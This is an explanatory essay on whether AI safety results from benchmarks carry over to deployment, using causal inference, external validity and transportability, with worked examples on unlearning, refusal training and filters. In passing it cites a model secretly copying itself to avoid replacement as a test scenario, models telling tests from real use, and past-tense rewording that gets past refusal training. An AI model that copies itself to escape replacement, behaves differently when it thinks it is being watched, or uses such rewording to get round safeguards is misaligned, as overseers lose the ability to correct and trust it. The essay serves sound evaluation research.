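# Carrying AI safety results from benchmarks to deployment: when a method's success in testing can be trusted

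## Why a safety result may not carry over from test to deployment

A safety method is a change that developers make to an AI model, or to the software around it, so that the model produces harmful output less often. Researchers usually measure such a method on a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Developers then use the method in a product with different users, inputs and software, where the benchmark result does not always hold. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, compared two methods for removing the content of certain books from a language model. NPO left less of the content in the model than RMU did (2.10 against 24.44, where lower is better), but after the model was compressed to 4-bit numbers, NPO scored 30.30 and RMU 8.16. Compression also removed more than half of the knowledge that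 the RMU model should have kept, so part of its low score reflects general damage to the model. Still, a developer who chose NPO for its benchmark score and then compressed the model to save memory would have ended up with the model that retained more of the books.

The problem is much older than AI. Social scientists study it as external validity, the extent to which a causal finding holds for other units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. The theory of transportability, a newer branch of statistics, describes when researchers can calculate an effect in a new setting by combining experiments done elsewhere with observations of the new setting. Both apply directly to safety methods. The source setting is the benchmark or experiment where researchers tested the method, and the target setting is the deployment where someone wants to apply the result.

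### Failure rates, contrasts and rankings

In experimental terms, a safety method is a treatment. Here $M$ is the method applied, $Y$ is the outcome (say, whether the model gave a harmful answer), and a star marks anything measured in the target setting. "The result carried over" can mean that the method's failure rate (its level) stayed the same, that the method contrast stayed the same, or only that the better method remained better. The method contrast is the difference in outcome between two methods, or between a method and none, in one setting. The invented figures below show how these meanings differ.

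| Failure rate | Benchmark | Deployment A | Deployment B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 20% | 40% | 40% |
| Method 1 | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Method 2 | 5% | 16% | 12% |

In deployment A, every failure rate at least doubles, and Method 1 fails five times as often as it did on the benchmark. It is still the best choice, and it prevents 30 failures in every hundred cases, up from 18. Its lead over Method 2 has grown from 3 percentage points to 6 but has shrunk as a ratio, so anyone describing the size of the lead has to specify which measure they are using. The ranking is the same on both measures. Deployment B shows a ranking reversal, a change of setting that changes which of two methods does better. A developer who knows only that Method 1 fails more often than it did in testing cannot tell which of these situations applies, and the remedies differ. In A, switching methods would make things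 worse, so the developer needs further safeguards or a narrower product.

Averages can hide this kind of movement. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models on four safety benchmarks, both directly and inside scaffolds, the software that wraps a model and organises its work. One scaffold, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, sends each part to a separate call of the model and merges the answers. The study scored 60,112 responses in all, and map-reduce lowered measured safety by an average of 7.3 percentage points. On a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points under map-reduce while Llama 4 gained 18.8 on the same items. The gap between them therefore moved by 35.6 points, and the same arithmetic applies when comparing methods instead of models. If Opus started ahead, it stayed ahead only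 if its lead was more than 35.6 points, almost the full range of the six models' scores (11 to 49 percent).

### Three families of methods and their tests

Unlearning methods are meant to remove particular knowledge from a trained model. The developer chooses a forget set, the data whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, which represents everything the model should still know. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two penalties, one for remembering the forget set and one for losing knowledge of the retain set.

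Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Typically the developer shows it examples of such requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for preferring a refusal to a harmful reply. The training changes when the model will use its knowledge of how to comply, but does not remove that knowledge.

Robustness defences are meant to keep a model's behaviour correct or harmless when its inputs change, whether because of a new camera, a new population of users or an adversary who alters the input. Adversarial training includes adversarially altered inputs in the training data, while other defences filter or clean the input before the model receives it.

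Tests of all these methods are simpler than deployment, to limit costs, allow fair comparisons and avoid harm. A script can mark thousands of multiple-choice answers, whereas free text needs a human judge or a second model. Two methods can be compared fairly only on the same items under the same conditions, and no two products have the same traffic. It would be dangerous to test whether a model can help build a weapon by having it help build one, so the most popular unlearning benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects as a stand-in for the hazardous work.

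Each of these simplifications can change the score. When Gringras gave models otherwise identical items in multiple-choice and open-ended form, the models looked safer in the open-ended form, by 4.8 points on a test of social bias and 19.6 points on sycophancy. The two formats need different scoring procedures, so Gringras attributes the gap to measurement rather than to any change in the models. Even so, someone who has only the multiple-choice score can't be sure how safe the model will be in a product where users type free text.

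The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" to mean that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. It attributes the gap partly to benchmarks that fail to measure the ability they claim to measure, as when a model finds the right option by a shortcut. Even a sound benchmark provides little information about how real users will behave, and no test can cover every future failure. In one study the report cites, models tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about the same on benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts. In another, which covered more than 300,000 real interactions, medical models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous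 answers. Putting a harmful request into the past tense got around some refusal training. Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

The warmth study found a difference that the benchmarks missed. The medical study and the past-tense trick show that failures occur, but not whether another method would have done better under the same conditions.

### Causal vocabulary

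A claim about a safety method is a causal claim that applying the method will reduce failures by a given amount. It helps to draw this claim as a causal diagram, in which each variable is a node and an arrow means that one variable directly influences another. In *External Validity*, Pearl and Bareinboim (2014) give each node a function that determines the variable's value from its direct causes and from background factors outside the diagram. Much of what one assumes in drawing a diagram is expressed by the arrows one leaves out. For instance, someone who draws no arrow from the user's language to the refusal decision assumes that, other things equal, the model refuses as reliably in Zulu as in English.

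The do-operator represents setting a variable directly. To work out $do(m)$, one replaces the function that normally determines which method runs with the constant $m$ and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. $P(y \mid do(m))$ is then the probability of outcome $y$ if the developer applied $m$ to every case. $P(y \mid m)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $m$ happened to be running, and it can be very different.

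Suppose a company handles 1,000 hostile conversations and 1,000 ordinary ones, and runs an output filter on 90 percent of the hostile conversations and 10 percent of the ordinary ones. The filter halves failures in both groups, from 20 to 10 percent among the hostile and from 2 to 1 percent among the ordinary. The company's logs will nevertheless show failures in 9.1 percent of filtered conversations and in only 3.8 percent of unfiltered ones, because most of the filtered ones were hostile to begin with. Filtering everything would give a failure rate of 5.5 percent, and filtering nothing would give 11. The kind of conversation, call it $Z$, is a confounder: a common cause of the treatment and the outcome. In this example one can remove its influence by comparing like with like and then averaging over the true shares of each kind:

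$$P(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_z P(y \mid m, z)\,P(z)$$

The misleading figure from the logs uses the same terms but weights them by $P(z \mid m)$, the share of each kind among the conversations that got the filter.

The correction works because a path in the diagram can make two variables associated, and conditioning on a variable (looking only at cases where it takes a given value) can block that path. Here the path runs from the filter back to the kind of conversation and then forward to the failure, and conditioning on $Z$ blocks it.

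Conditioning also blocks a chain, in which one variable acts on another through a third. The map-reduce scaffold that Gringras tested dropped the answer options from most of the partial questions it sent out, so it affected scores partly by changing the question's format. Comparing scaffolded and direct answers within a single format blocks that route. Gringras tried something close to this with a different scaffold that included the whole question in every call. It barely changed the number of safe or correct answers out of 1,100, which was 772 either way in multiple choice and 837 against 843 in free text. Blocking the route helps if one wants to know what else a scaffold does, but it is a mistake if one wants the full effect of a scaffold that will still drop the options in deployment.

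Conditioning on a common effect does the opposite and opens a path between its causes. Pearl and Bareinboim give the example of two independent coins. Once a witness reports that at least one landed tails, heads on the first guarantees tails on the second. Similarly, a safety team might review only the conversations in which the prompt was strange or the answer was harmful. Even if strangeness and harm are unrelated in the traffic as a whole, every ordinary prompt in the team's files comes with a harmful answer, so ordinary prompts look more dangerous than strange ones. The same distortion can affect anything that depends on the common effect, such as a training set built from those files.

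Benchmarks mostly avoid confounding because the researcher decides which method runs on which item. They give $P(y \mid do(m))$ for the source setting. The developer needs $P^*(y \mid do(m))$, the same quantity for the target setting, but deployment logs alone supply at best $P^*(y \mid m)$.

### External validity: threats and licences

In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a chapter for researchers on teaching, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in a particular experiment. External validity concerns which populations, settings, treatments and measurements the effect generalises to, a question they thought nobody could ever completely answer. They also warned that the two often conflict, because a design feature that strengthens one may weaken the other. For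 example, a benchmark's fixed items make comparisons fair but also remove much of what is peculiar to deployment.

Campbell and Stanley's chapter lists twelve threats to validity, four of them external. A preliminary test may change how subjects respond to the treatment. The selection of subjects may interact with the treatment. Subjects may react to the experimental arrangements themselves, and earlier treatments may interfere with later ones. These threats have counterparts in AI. For example, a model may recognise a test, or a developer may add a defence that researchers measured alone to three others. Campbell and Stanley also judged studies that measure one group once, after treatment and with no comparison, to be of "almost no scientific value". A failure rate measured only with a model's safety method switched on has the same flaw as evidence that the method works, though it may be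 a good estimate of how often the model fails.

Four decades later, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) reworked the scheme in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*. They define an effect as the difference between what happened under a treatment and what would have happened to the same subjects without it. Following the psychologist Lee Cronbach, they describe every experiment by its units, treatments, observations and settings. They argue that most experiments are highly local in all four, while readers want general conclusions. They give the example of Endostatin, a drug that shrank tumours in Judah Folkman's laboratory in Boston but failed for other respected researchers, even when Folkman's group shipped them the drug. The others succeeded only after visiting the laboratory to learn how to make, store, handle and inject it. The original finding was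 true, but it depended on conditions that Folkman's group had not known to record.

Definitions of external validity differ in whether they concern levels or contrasts. The economist Charles Manski, whom Pearl and Bareinboim quote, requires the treated group's outcomes to have the same distribution in the experiment as in the actual programme. This is a requirement about levels, and deployment A in the table above does not meet it. Campbell and Stanley ask only whether the effect, which is a contrast, generalises, and it can do so even when every level shifts.

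Athey and Imbens (2016), in *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments*, point out that no study design, including a randomised experiment, can guarantee external validity. They trace most concerns about external validity to the fact that treatments affect different units differently and settings contain different units. They recommend running experiments in several settings or adjusting for the differences that can be measured. They also report an analysis of seven randomised trials of microfinance programmes whose results were remarkably consistent. A result may fail to transfer, but this should be checked in each case rather than assumed.

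Pearl and Bareinboim complain that the tradition's literature consists mainly of threats, or accounts of what might go wrong, and rarely states licensing assumptions, the conditions that would justify applying a result in a new setting. They give three reasons. First, a researcher who cites threats looks prudent, while one who states assumptions seems to endorse them. Second, more explicit assumptions attract more criticism. Third, threats can be described in plain English with a few familiar stories, but stating assumptions requires a formal language for how two settings differ. Their selection diagrams provide this language by marking the mechanisms that may differ between the settings.

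The evaluation gap, as Bengio and colleagues describe it, is also a list of threats. It gives a developer reason to worry about any benchmark result but no way to decide which ones to use. A licence for the output filter in the earlier example might consist of two assumptions: within each kind of conversation, the filter works as well in deployment as in testing, and the logs show how common each kind is. If both hold, the developer can calculate the deployed failure rate. A critic who knows that attackers have been studying the filter can say that the first assumption is false. Such licences require knowing which mechanisms stay the same across two settings, which Pearl and Bareinboim admit demands more than knowing how either setting works.

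## Stating the claim and the deployment it is meant for

A claim such as "this filter works" is too vague to carry over to a deployment or to reject, because it does not specify the inputs, the comparison or the surrounding product. In *Elements of External Validity*, the political scientists Egami and Hartman (2023) divide external validity into four dimensions: units, treatments, outcomes and contexts. They argue that no experiment is externally valid in general, because a completely different experiment should give a different result. Anyone who wants to use a finding therefore has to name a target on each dimension.

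### The target effect and its four assumptions

Suppose a benchmark compares a method $m_1$ with an alternative $m_0$, which may be another method or none. It estimates

$$\tau = E_P\left[\,Y(m_1, c) - Y(m_0, c)\,\right]$$

Here $Y(m_1, c)$ is the outcome a given unit would have under $m_1$ in context $c$, and $E_P$ is the average over the units in the experiment. The developer wants what Egami and Hartman call the target population average treatment effect:

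$$\tau^* = E_{P^*}\left[\,Y^*(m_1^*, c^*) - Y^*(m_0^*, c^*)\,\right]$$

Here the star applies to all four dimensions. Statisticians often put a star only on the population $P$, which assumes that everything else stays the same. Egami and Hartman make one assumption about each dimension. Together with the usual conditions of a sound experiment, these assumptions let a researcher infer $\tau^*$ from $\tau$.

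For a safety method, the units are prompts and the people who send them. The assumption is that a unit's chance of being in the experiment is unrelated to how strongly the treatment affects it, after adjusting for measured characteristics. This holds if the units are randomly sampled from the target population or if the treatment affects every unit equally. It fails when something unmeasured influences both a unit's chance of inclusion and the size of the effect. If a benchmark contains mostly blatant requests, and refusal training works best on blatant requests, the benchmark will overstate the effect unless researchers record how blatant each request is and adjust for it.

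The claim must also specify the unit it counts. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Users receive responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from what Anthropic published.

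The treatment is an exact version of the method, applied to an exact base model. The assumption here is that the tested and deployed versions of the treatment have the same average effect. Egami and Hartman discuss a door-to-door canvassing experiment in Miami whose organisers might struggle to find equally good canvassers for a larger campaign. In software, changing a single setting can create a similar problem. If a claim about the unlearning method NPO left out numerical precision, it would cover both the original model and the compressed one, which retained far more of the books. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and recommend replacing coarse labels such as "GPT-4" with access dates, checksums of the model's weights, compression methods and the settings used to generate answers.

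The outcome is the measure of harm, and the assumption is that the method has the same average effect on the measured outcome as on the one that matters. Egami and Hartman give the example of an experiment in Zimbabwe on whether fear discourages dissent. For ethical and practical reasons, the researcher could not measure attendance at opposition meetings, and instead recorded whether people would wear a wristband with a pro-democracy slogan. Measuring the right concept helps but isn't enough, because a treatment may have different effects after one year and after two, even if both outcomes are fair measures of the same concept. Safety benchmarks usually score text rather than harm to people. As Yu and colleagues point out, halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve users' exposure to harm, because nobody has checked how the scale relates to actual harm.

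The context is the system around the model, including its instructions, tools, filters and monitoring. Egami and Hartman assume that the context affects the outcome only through variables that someone has measured, which they call context moderators. Writing $w$ for their values, the assumption is

$$Y(m, w, c) = Y(m, w, c^*)$$

If $w$ records whether the model has tools and whether a filter checks its output, then two products that agree on both must give the same outcome for the same prompt and method. Randomisation inside a benchmark cannot make this true, so the developer has to argue for it from how the products work. The method must also not change the moderators, so conversation length would be a poor choice if refusals make people leave early.

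Some variables could belong to either units or contexts. Egami and Hartman classify such a variable by whether it varies within the experiment. If no benchmark item gives the model tools, the benchmark has no data on how tools alter the method's effect, and the developer must rely on an assumption about context. If half the items provide tools, researchers can estimate the effect with and without them and adjust for the difference, which replaces part of that assumption with data.

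### Magnitude, sign and ranking

A magnitude claim gives a value or a range for $\tau^*$, for example that a method prevents at least ten harmful answers in every hundred. A sign claim gives only the direction, for example that $\tau^*$ is below zero when $Y$ is failure. A ranking claim, that one method beats another, is a sign claim in which $m_0$ is the other method. It needs its own evidence because even if two methods are both better than using no method in the source and in the target, their order can reverse between the two, as it did in the invented deployment B.

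Egami and Hartman state the assumptions about treatments and outcomes as equalities, which a magnitude claim needs. A sign claim can hold despite some error, as long as the combined error from all four dimensions does not outweigh the effect. Egami and Hartman's sign-generalization test is for these weaker claims. In the invented figures, Method 1 prevented 18 failures per hundred on the benchmark, but only 3 more than Method 2. The claim that Method 1 works would still hold after an error of 10 points, but the ranking could reverse. Good methods often differ less from one another than from no method at all, so a smaller error can reverse their ranking. However, an error that adds the same amount to both methods' failure rates cancels out of the comparison.

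Rankings also take more data to establish. By Kaur's calculation, a model with a true failure rate of 1 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of getting through 299 independent prompts without a failure. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between that model and one that fails 0.5 percent of the time, a researcher needs about 3,679 prompts for each model. With AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, the chance would be less than 25 percent.

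*Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, argues that scoring both methods by the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid comparison. The argument draws on measurement theory, the study of how to represent concepts as numbers. For example, a scorer might count every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. It would then mark a refusal-trained model's refusals as safe and an unlearned model's harmless nonsense as harmful, although neither reply helps an attacker.

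### Rewriting a loose claim

To decide whether a claim carries over to deployment, someone needs it in roughly this form: in *this system*, for *these prompts and users*, applying *this version of the method* to *this base model* instead of *this alternative* changes *this outcome* by *this amount, or in this direction*.

Take the claim "this method removes hazardous knowledge", made about an unlearning method. One full version, with invented details, would be:

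> Applying version 1.2 of the method to the 4-bit compressed March release of the model at least halves the share of sessions that yield correct help with dangerous pathogens beyond what a search engine provides, compared with the same compressed model untreated. Two virologists judge whether a session yields such help. The claim covers requests from people with a biology degree who may rephrase and retry for a day. It applies when the model runs in the company's chat product with web search on and customers cannot retrain it.

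This is a magnitude claim. It would be a sign claim if it said "lowers" instead of "at least halves", and a ranking claim if it also compared the method with a rival instead of the untreated model. A company that publishes its model's weights could not use the clause about retraining and would need evidence about people who do retrain the model.

The table compares the full claim with what a multiple-choice benchmark such as WMDP can provide.

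| Part of the claim | What the benchmark covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Units | Fixed exam questions | Rephrased requests, other languages, persistent users |
| Treatment | The model as the researchers tested it | Compression, later updates, retraining |
| Outcome | How often the model picks the right option | Whether it gives correct help in free text, and whether a person could use that help |
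| Context | The model on its own | Web search, tools, filters, the company's instructions |

Researchers can compare the treated and untreated models by giving both the same benchmark questions, but the benchmark alone cannot show that the treatment "at least halves" successful sessions. Without a way to convert accuracy into successful sessions, a fall in accuracy from 60 to 30 percent can support at most a sign claim, that the treatment makes successful sessions less common. Even that requires lower accuracy to go with less help from the model, and a model might stop picking the right option yet still explain the answer in prose.

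### Declaring the assumptions

Kaur gives three conditions for inferring from a safety test that a model will be safe in deployment. Statistical sufficiency means the sample is large enough to separate a real difference from noise. Distributional validity means the test inputs represent the deployment inputs. Structural generalization means the model passed because it has some underlying safety property, and would therefore also pass on other prompts, including reworded ones.

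A bigger benchmark automatically improves only statistical sufficiency. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 prompts, we can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than 0.57 percent of such prompts, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in a thousand prompts still has a 59 percent chance of passing all 520. Both figures hold only if the prompts are independent. If the prompts come in groups of ten from shared templates, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

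Without distributional validity, even a huge clean test puts no upper limit on the deployed failure rate. All the failures could fall on one kind of prompt that almost never occurs in the test but makes up nearly all of the deployed traffic. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. But the real queries came from ordinary chat, while the benchmarks imitate attackers. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, so how well they represent hostile traffic is unknown.

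Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to publish and defend assumptions of this sort, and that outside experts should review the defence. For tests of dangerous capabilities in existing models, they list three assumptions: that the testers have considered every relevant route to harm, that a model which fails the test task could not do the dangerous task, and that the testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. The second assumption matters most for the unlearning claim, because a low multiple-choice score is reassuring only if nobody could get real help from a model that fails the questions.

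Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify these assumptions when the danger is human misuse, but see no clear way to do so for harm that an AI system causes on its own initiative. Without that justification, they would allow no conclusions beyond the specific tests, and they would stop development of high-risk systems. Stopping development is far more demanding than listing the assumptions. They say developers cannot currently justify many of the assumptions, so a regulator who followed the proposal strictly would have to halt some work at once.

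Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) propose a milder procedure in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, which is mainly about systems that judge people, such as hiring tools. Their "Validity Case" ties a specific claim to its evidence and limits, and specifies what to do if the justification fails: narrow the use, gather more evidence, withdraw the claim, or review decisions already made. Under this procedure, a developer who could not show that an unlearning method survives retraining might still offer the model through a service that does not allow retraining. Some of this already has a legal basis. Mukundan and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act covers assumptions about what data measure in high-risk systems, while voluntary guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, recommends documenting assumptions.

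### Questionnaire-style tests and the case for them

Many safety tests describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. In one item from a benchmark called TrustLLM, the model is a babysitter and chooses between exposing the child to a potentially lethal danger and keeping it safe and entertained. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers reveal little about an agent, which is a model connected to software (a scaffold) that lets it take actions. Inferring an agent's general safety from these answers requires assuming that they match the model's behaviour inside a scaffold and that this behaviour is consistent across real situations. The paper concentrates on the first assumption, which involves a change in context, because the scaffold is added, and a change in outcome, from what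 the model writes about an action to what it does.

They illustrate the gap with a model that is about to be replaced. A questionnaire would state that the model will be retired tomorrow and could secretly copy itself, then ask whether it will. An agent at work in the same company would receive a fire safety policy, chat messages about lunch and an email about the next day's software update, and would have to work out from these that it was about to be replaced. It would also have no list of answers to choose from. It would act in many small steps, respond to what happened after each, and rely on memory and planning that the bare model lacks.

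Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's evidence is suggestive, but they call it preliminary and the question open. Models often change their answers after trivial rewording, and scaffolds can greatly change performance. A simple scaffold raised success on an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 percent to as much as 74, but a large change in ability need not reverse a safety ranking. Gringras's results suggest that the effect on safety depends on the scaffold, since map-reduce lowered measured safety and another scaffold barely affected it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that questionnaires may be valid for narrow risks in chat products. For agents, they ask test authors to show that, across a range of scaffolds and situations, a test detects model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have the flaw in question.

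The best argument for simple benchmarks is that they allow controlled comparison. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) give three sufficient conditions for this: the test data are independent of the models, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them. A benchmark that meets these conditions supports conclusions about which model makes fewer errors on that problem, and even about which training choices reduce errors. Deployment logs rarely allow such a clean comparison because of confounding. For any broader conclusion, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference, listing the conditions it needs, collecting evidence for and against those conditions, and narrowing the inference to fit that evidence.

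Defenders can add that many benchmarks carry warnings about their scope, and the review by Yu and colleagues partly supports this. Of the 210 benchmarks it covers, 198 acknowledge some uncertainty, usually in a disclaimer, but only 72 specify which risks they leave out. The gaps can be large, since 143 of the benchmarks rely on isolated, single-turn exchanges. TrustLLM discusses its shortcomings at length, but according to Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, it never warns that results for a bare model may not extend to agents built on that model. A general warning that a score is uncertain doesn't help a reader judge whether the score applies to an agent.

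People who build benchmarks see a similar gap. For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks in universities and industry between November 2025 and January 2026. The developers said benchmarks should measure progress, allow comparison between models and hold companies to account, but they often did not know whether anyone used theirs in these ways. For their own safety decisions, those in industry relied on attack exercises, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. One developer suspected that companies publish safety benchmarks partly as public relations. All five knew that harmful content and ideas of safety change over time, but only one regularly updated a benchmark, and that developer estimated an expiry date for each dataset.

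These views come from five people, recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and social media, so we cannot tell how common the views are. But their accounts show that a benchmark's author may not have a particular deployment in mind or know where the scores are used. In that case, the developer who relies on a score has to state which deployment the claim covers and the date after which the evidence needs renewing.

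## Mapping the differences between test and deployment

Suppose 20 percent of a benchmark's requests and 35 percent of a product's traffic concern chemistry. The benchmark result may need no correction if the difference arose because several chemistry companies bought the product, but it may be badly wrong if the product has attracted people who want to make poisons. The developer therefore needs to know which mechanisms produce the differences between two settings, as well as what the differences are. Pearl and Bareinboim devised selection diagrams to record these mechanisms.

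### Selection diagrams

To draw one, a researcher starts with a causal diagram that holds in both settings. Wherever the function that determines a variable, or the distribution of the background factors that influence it, might differ between source and target, the researcher adds a selection node $S$ with an arrow into that variable. Nobody measures $S$. It stands for whatever makes the settings differ at that point, and moving from benchmark to deployment means giving it its deployment value, $s^*$:

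$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = P(y \mid do(m), s^*)$$

An arrow from $S$ to a variable means only that the variable's mechanism might differ between the two settings. Leaving the arrow out makes the much stronger claim that the variable responds to its causes in exactly the same way in both. A researcher can avoid all such claims by attaching a selection node to every variable, but then they can't assume that the settings share any mechanism, and the source experiment is useless for the target.

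Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect transportable if its value in the target can be computed uniquely from source experiments and observations from both settings, for every pair of source and target models that fits the diagram. The definition requires no experiment in the target. It requires knowing which of the models' functions might differ, but not the functions themselves. It also assumes enough data to know each distribution exactly, so sampling error is a separate problem.

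Their Theorem 1 gives researchers a way to show that an effect meets this definition. The researcher writes the effect as $P(y \mid do(m), z, s)$ and tries to rewrite it with the do-calculus, three rules for when one may drop an observation, replace an action with an observation, or drop an action. The effect is transportable if the rewriting reaches an expression in which $S$ appears only in terms without a do-operator. The researcher can then estimate the terms with a do-operator from the source experiments and the terms with $S$ from observations of the target. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that if no such rewriting of $P^*(y \mid do(m))$ exists, the effect is not transportable. Their algorithm returns either a formula for the effect or the part of the diagram that makes such a formula impossible.

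### Reweighting, proxies and intermediate variables

In Pearl and Bareinboim's simplest example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know what the treatment would do in New York, where people are older on average. The only selection node points at age, which means that people of the same age respond alike in both cities. For a safety method, $Z$ could be the kind of request, blatant or disguised, with more disguised requests in deployment. Then

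$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(m), z, s^*)\,P(z \mid do(m), s^*) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(m), z)\,P^*(z)$$

The first step splits the cases by kind of request. In the second step, $s^*$ drops out of the failure rate because, once we know the method and the kind of request, no open path leads from $S$ to the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim call a variable with this property S-admissible. The do-operator drops out of the weights because the method does not affect which requests arrive. The result is an average of the benchmark's failure rates for each kind of request, weighted by each kind's share in deployment.

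Demographers have reweighted like this for about a century, and it is tempting to do it with any label that a benchmark happens to record. But suppose the researchers in Los Angeles had recorded language proficiency instead of age. Proficiency does not change how anyone responds to the treatment, but it goes along with age, which does. If New Yorkers merely learn language skills younger, and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the trial result applies to New York as it stands:

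$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = P(y \mid do(m))$$

If the mix of ages differs, it may not.

In safety work, topic often serves as a proxy for intent in the same way. For example, a hypothetical refusal-trained model gives harmful answers to 20 percent of malicious requests and to no innocent ones, whatever the topic. On the benchmark, 20 percent of requests are malicious. Half of the malicious requests and an eighth of the innocent ones concern chemistry, so chemistry makes up 20 percent of all requests. The model fails on 10 percent of chemistry requests, 2.5 percent of the rest and 4 percent overall. In deployment, chemistry makes up 35 percent of requests, so reweighting the benchmark results by topic gives an estimated failure rate of 5.1 percent.

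That figure is wrong whichever explanation of the extra chemistry requests is right. If chemistry companies bought the product and the share of malicious requests stayed the same, the true rate is still 4 percent. If malicious users arrived, and malicious and benign users each choose topics as before, then 60 percent of requests must be malicious to bring chemistry up to 35 percent, and the true rate is 12 percent. Reweighting fails because the probability that a chemistry request is malicious differs between the benchmark and deployment.

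The topic counts are the same under both explanations, so the developer cannot use them to determine which is right. More data on the recorded variables may not help. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that any joint distribution of treatment, label and outcome that could arise when the label is a proxy could also arise when the label is the cause, although the two diagrams require different formulas. Data can rule out some diagrams, since each implies that certain variables are independent. To choose among the rest, the developer needs outside knowledge, such as who bought the product, or a sample of requests that someone has read and judged for intent.

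A recorded variable can also lie between the treatment and the outcome. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine a trial in which a drug's effect on cholesterol predicts its effect on heart disease. Manufacturers then start selling cholesterol-reducing products, which changes people's cholesterol levels with and without the drug, and someone wants to reassess the drug cheaply. For refusal training, the outcome might be whether a person ends a session with usable harmful help, which takes an expert to judge. The intermediate variable $R$ might be whether the model's first reply is a refusal, which a script can record. If the product's instructions make the model more obliging, the selection node points at $R$, and

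$$P^*(y \mid do(m)) = \sum_r P(y \mid do(m), r)\,P^*(r \mid do(m))$$

The do-operator stays in the weights because the method changes how often the model refuses. The developer needs the refusal rate in the product after refusal training, so logs from before the training give the wrong weights. Logs of the trained model give the right weights, written as $P^*(r \mid m)$, if no hidden factor influenced both which sessions got that model and how it first replied. A company can ensure this by assigning the trained model to a few sessions at random. A script can score the first replies without an expert.

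The formula also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the first reply and the final outcome. Skill at disguising requests would be such a factor. Perhaps only skilled people get past the first reply on the benchmark, while a product that refuses less often also lets through less skilled people, who may be less able to extract anything usable. Because $R$ is a common effect of $S$ and skill, conditioning on $R$ opens a path between them. The developer would have to record skill, or a close proxy, and condition on that too.

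### When the outcome's own mechanism differs

If an arrow runs directly from $S$ to the outcome, no set of recorded variables can block it. Such an arrow exists when, for example, the same reply to the same request does more harm in deployment because users there have the equipment to act on it. The developer then cannot work out the deployed failure rate from the benchmark alone. If nothing confounds method and outcome in the deployment's logs, that rate is $P^*(y \mid m)$, which the developer can estimate from the logs without using the benchmark.

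If there is also a hidden confounder, even the two sources of data together are not enough to determine the target effect. Bareinboim and Pearl prove this by constructing two models that produce the same available data but have different target effects. Their variables are abstract but can be read as describing a filter with a strict and a lenient mode. Half of all conversations are hostile, and the filter normally uses strict mode for exactly those. A failure is either giving a harmful answer or blocking a harmless one.

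In both models, the system in the source setting fails whenever the filter's mode does not suit the conversation. The mode always suits the conversation in the logs, so they contain no failures, but an experiment with strict filtering throughout produces failures in half of the conversations. In the target setting, the logs contain only failures, for a different reason in each model. In the first model, the system now fails when the mode suits the conversation and works when it does not, so strict filtering throughout would fail half of the time. In the second, the system fails in every case, including under strict filtering.

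The target logs leave it just as uncertain which mode is better overall, because they contain no innocent conversations under strict filtering and no hostile ones under lenient filtering.

These are worst-case results, because they allow every variable to change the size of every effect. Pearl and Bareinboim note that stronger assumptions, such as additive effects, allow more results to transfer. For instance, the difference in failure rate between two methods still carries over if deployment adds the same number of failures per hundred to both.

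### A diagram for refusal training

A fuller diagram for refusal training might have five nodes: the method $M$, the kind of request $Z$, the surrounding system $W$ (instructions, tools and filters), the model's internal state $H$, and the outcome $Y$. Arrows run from $M$, $Z$ and $W$ into $H$, because the training, the request and the instructions all affect the model's internal state. Arrows also run from $H$, $Z$ and $W$ into $Y$, because the internal state determines the reply, some requests are more dangerous to answer than others, and a filter may stop the reply.

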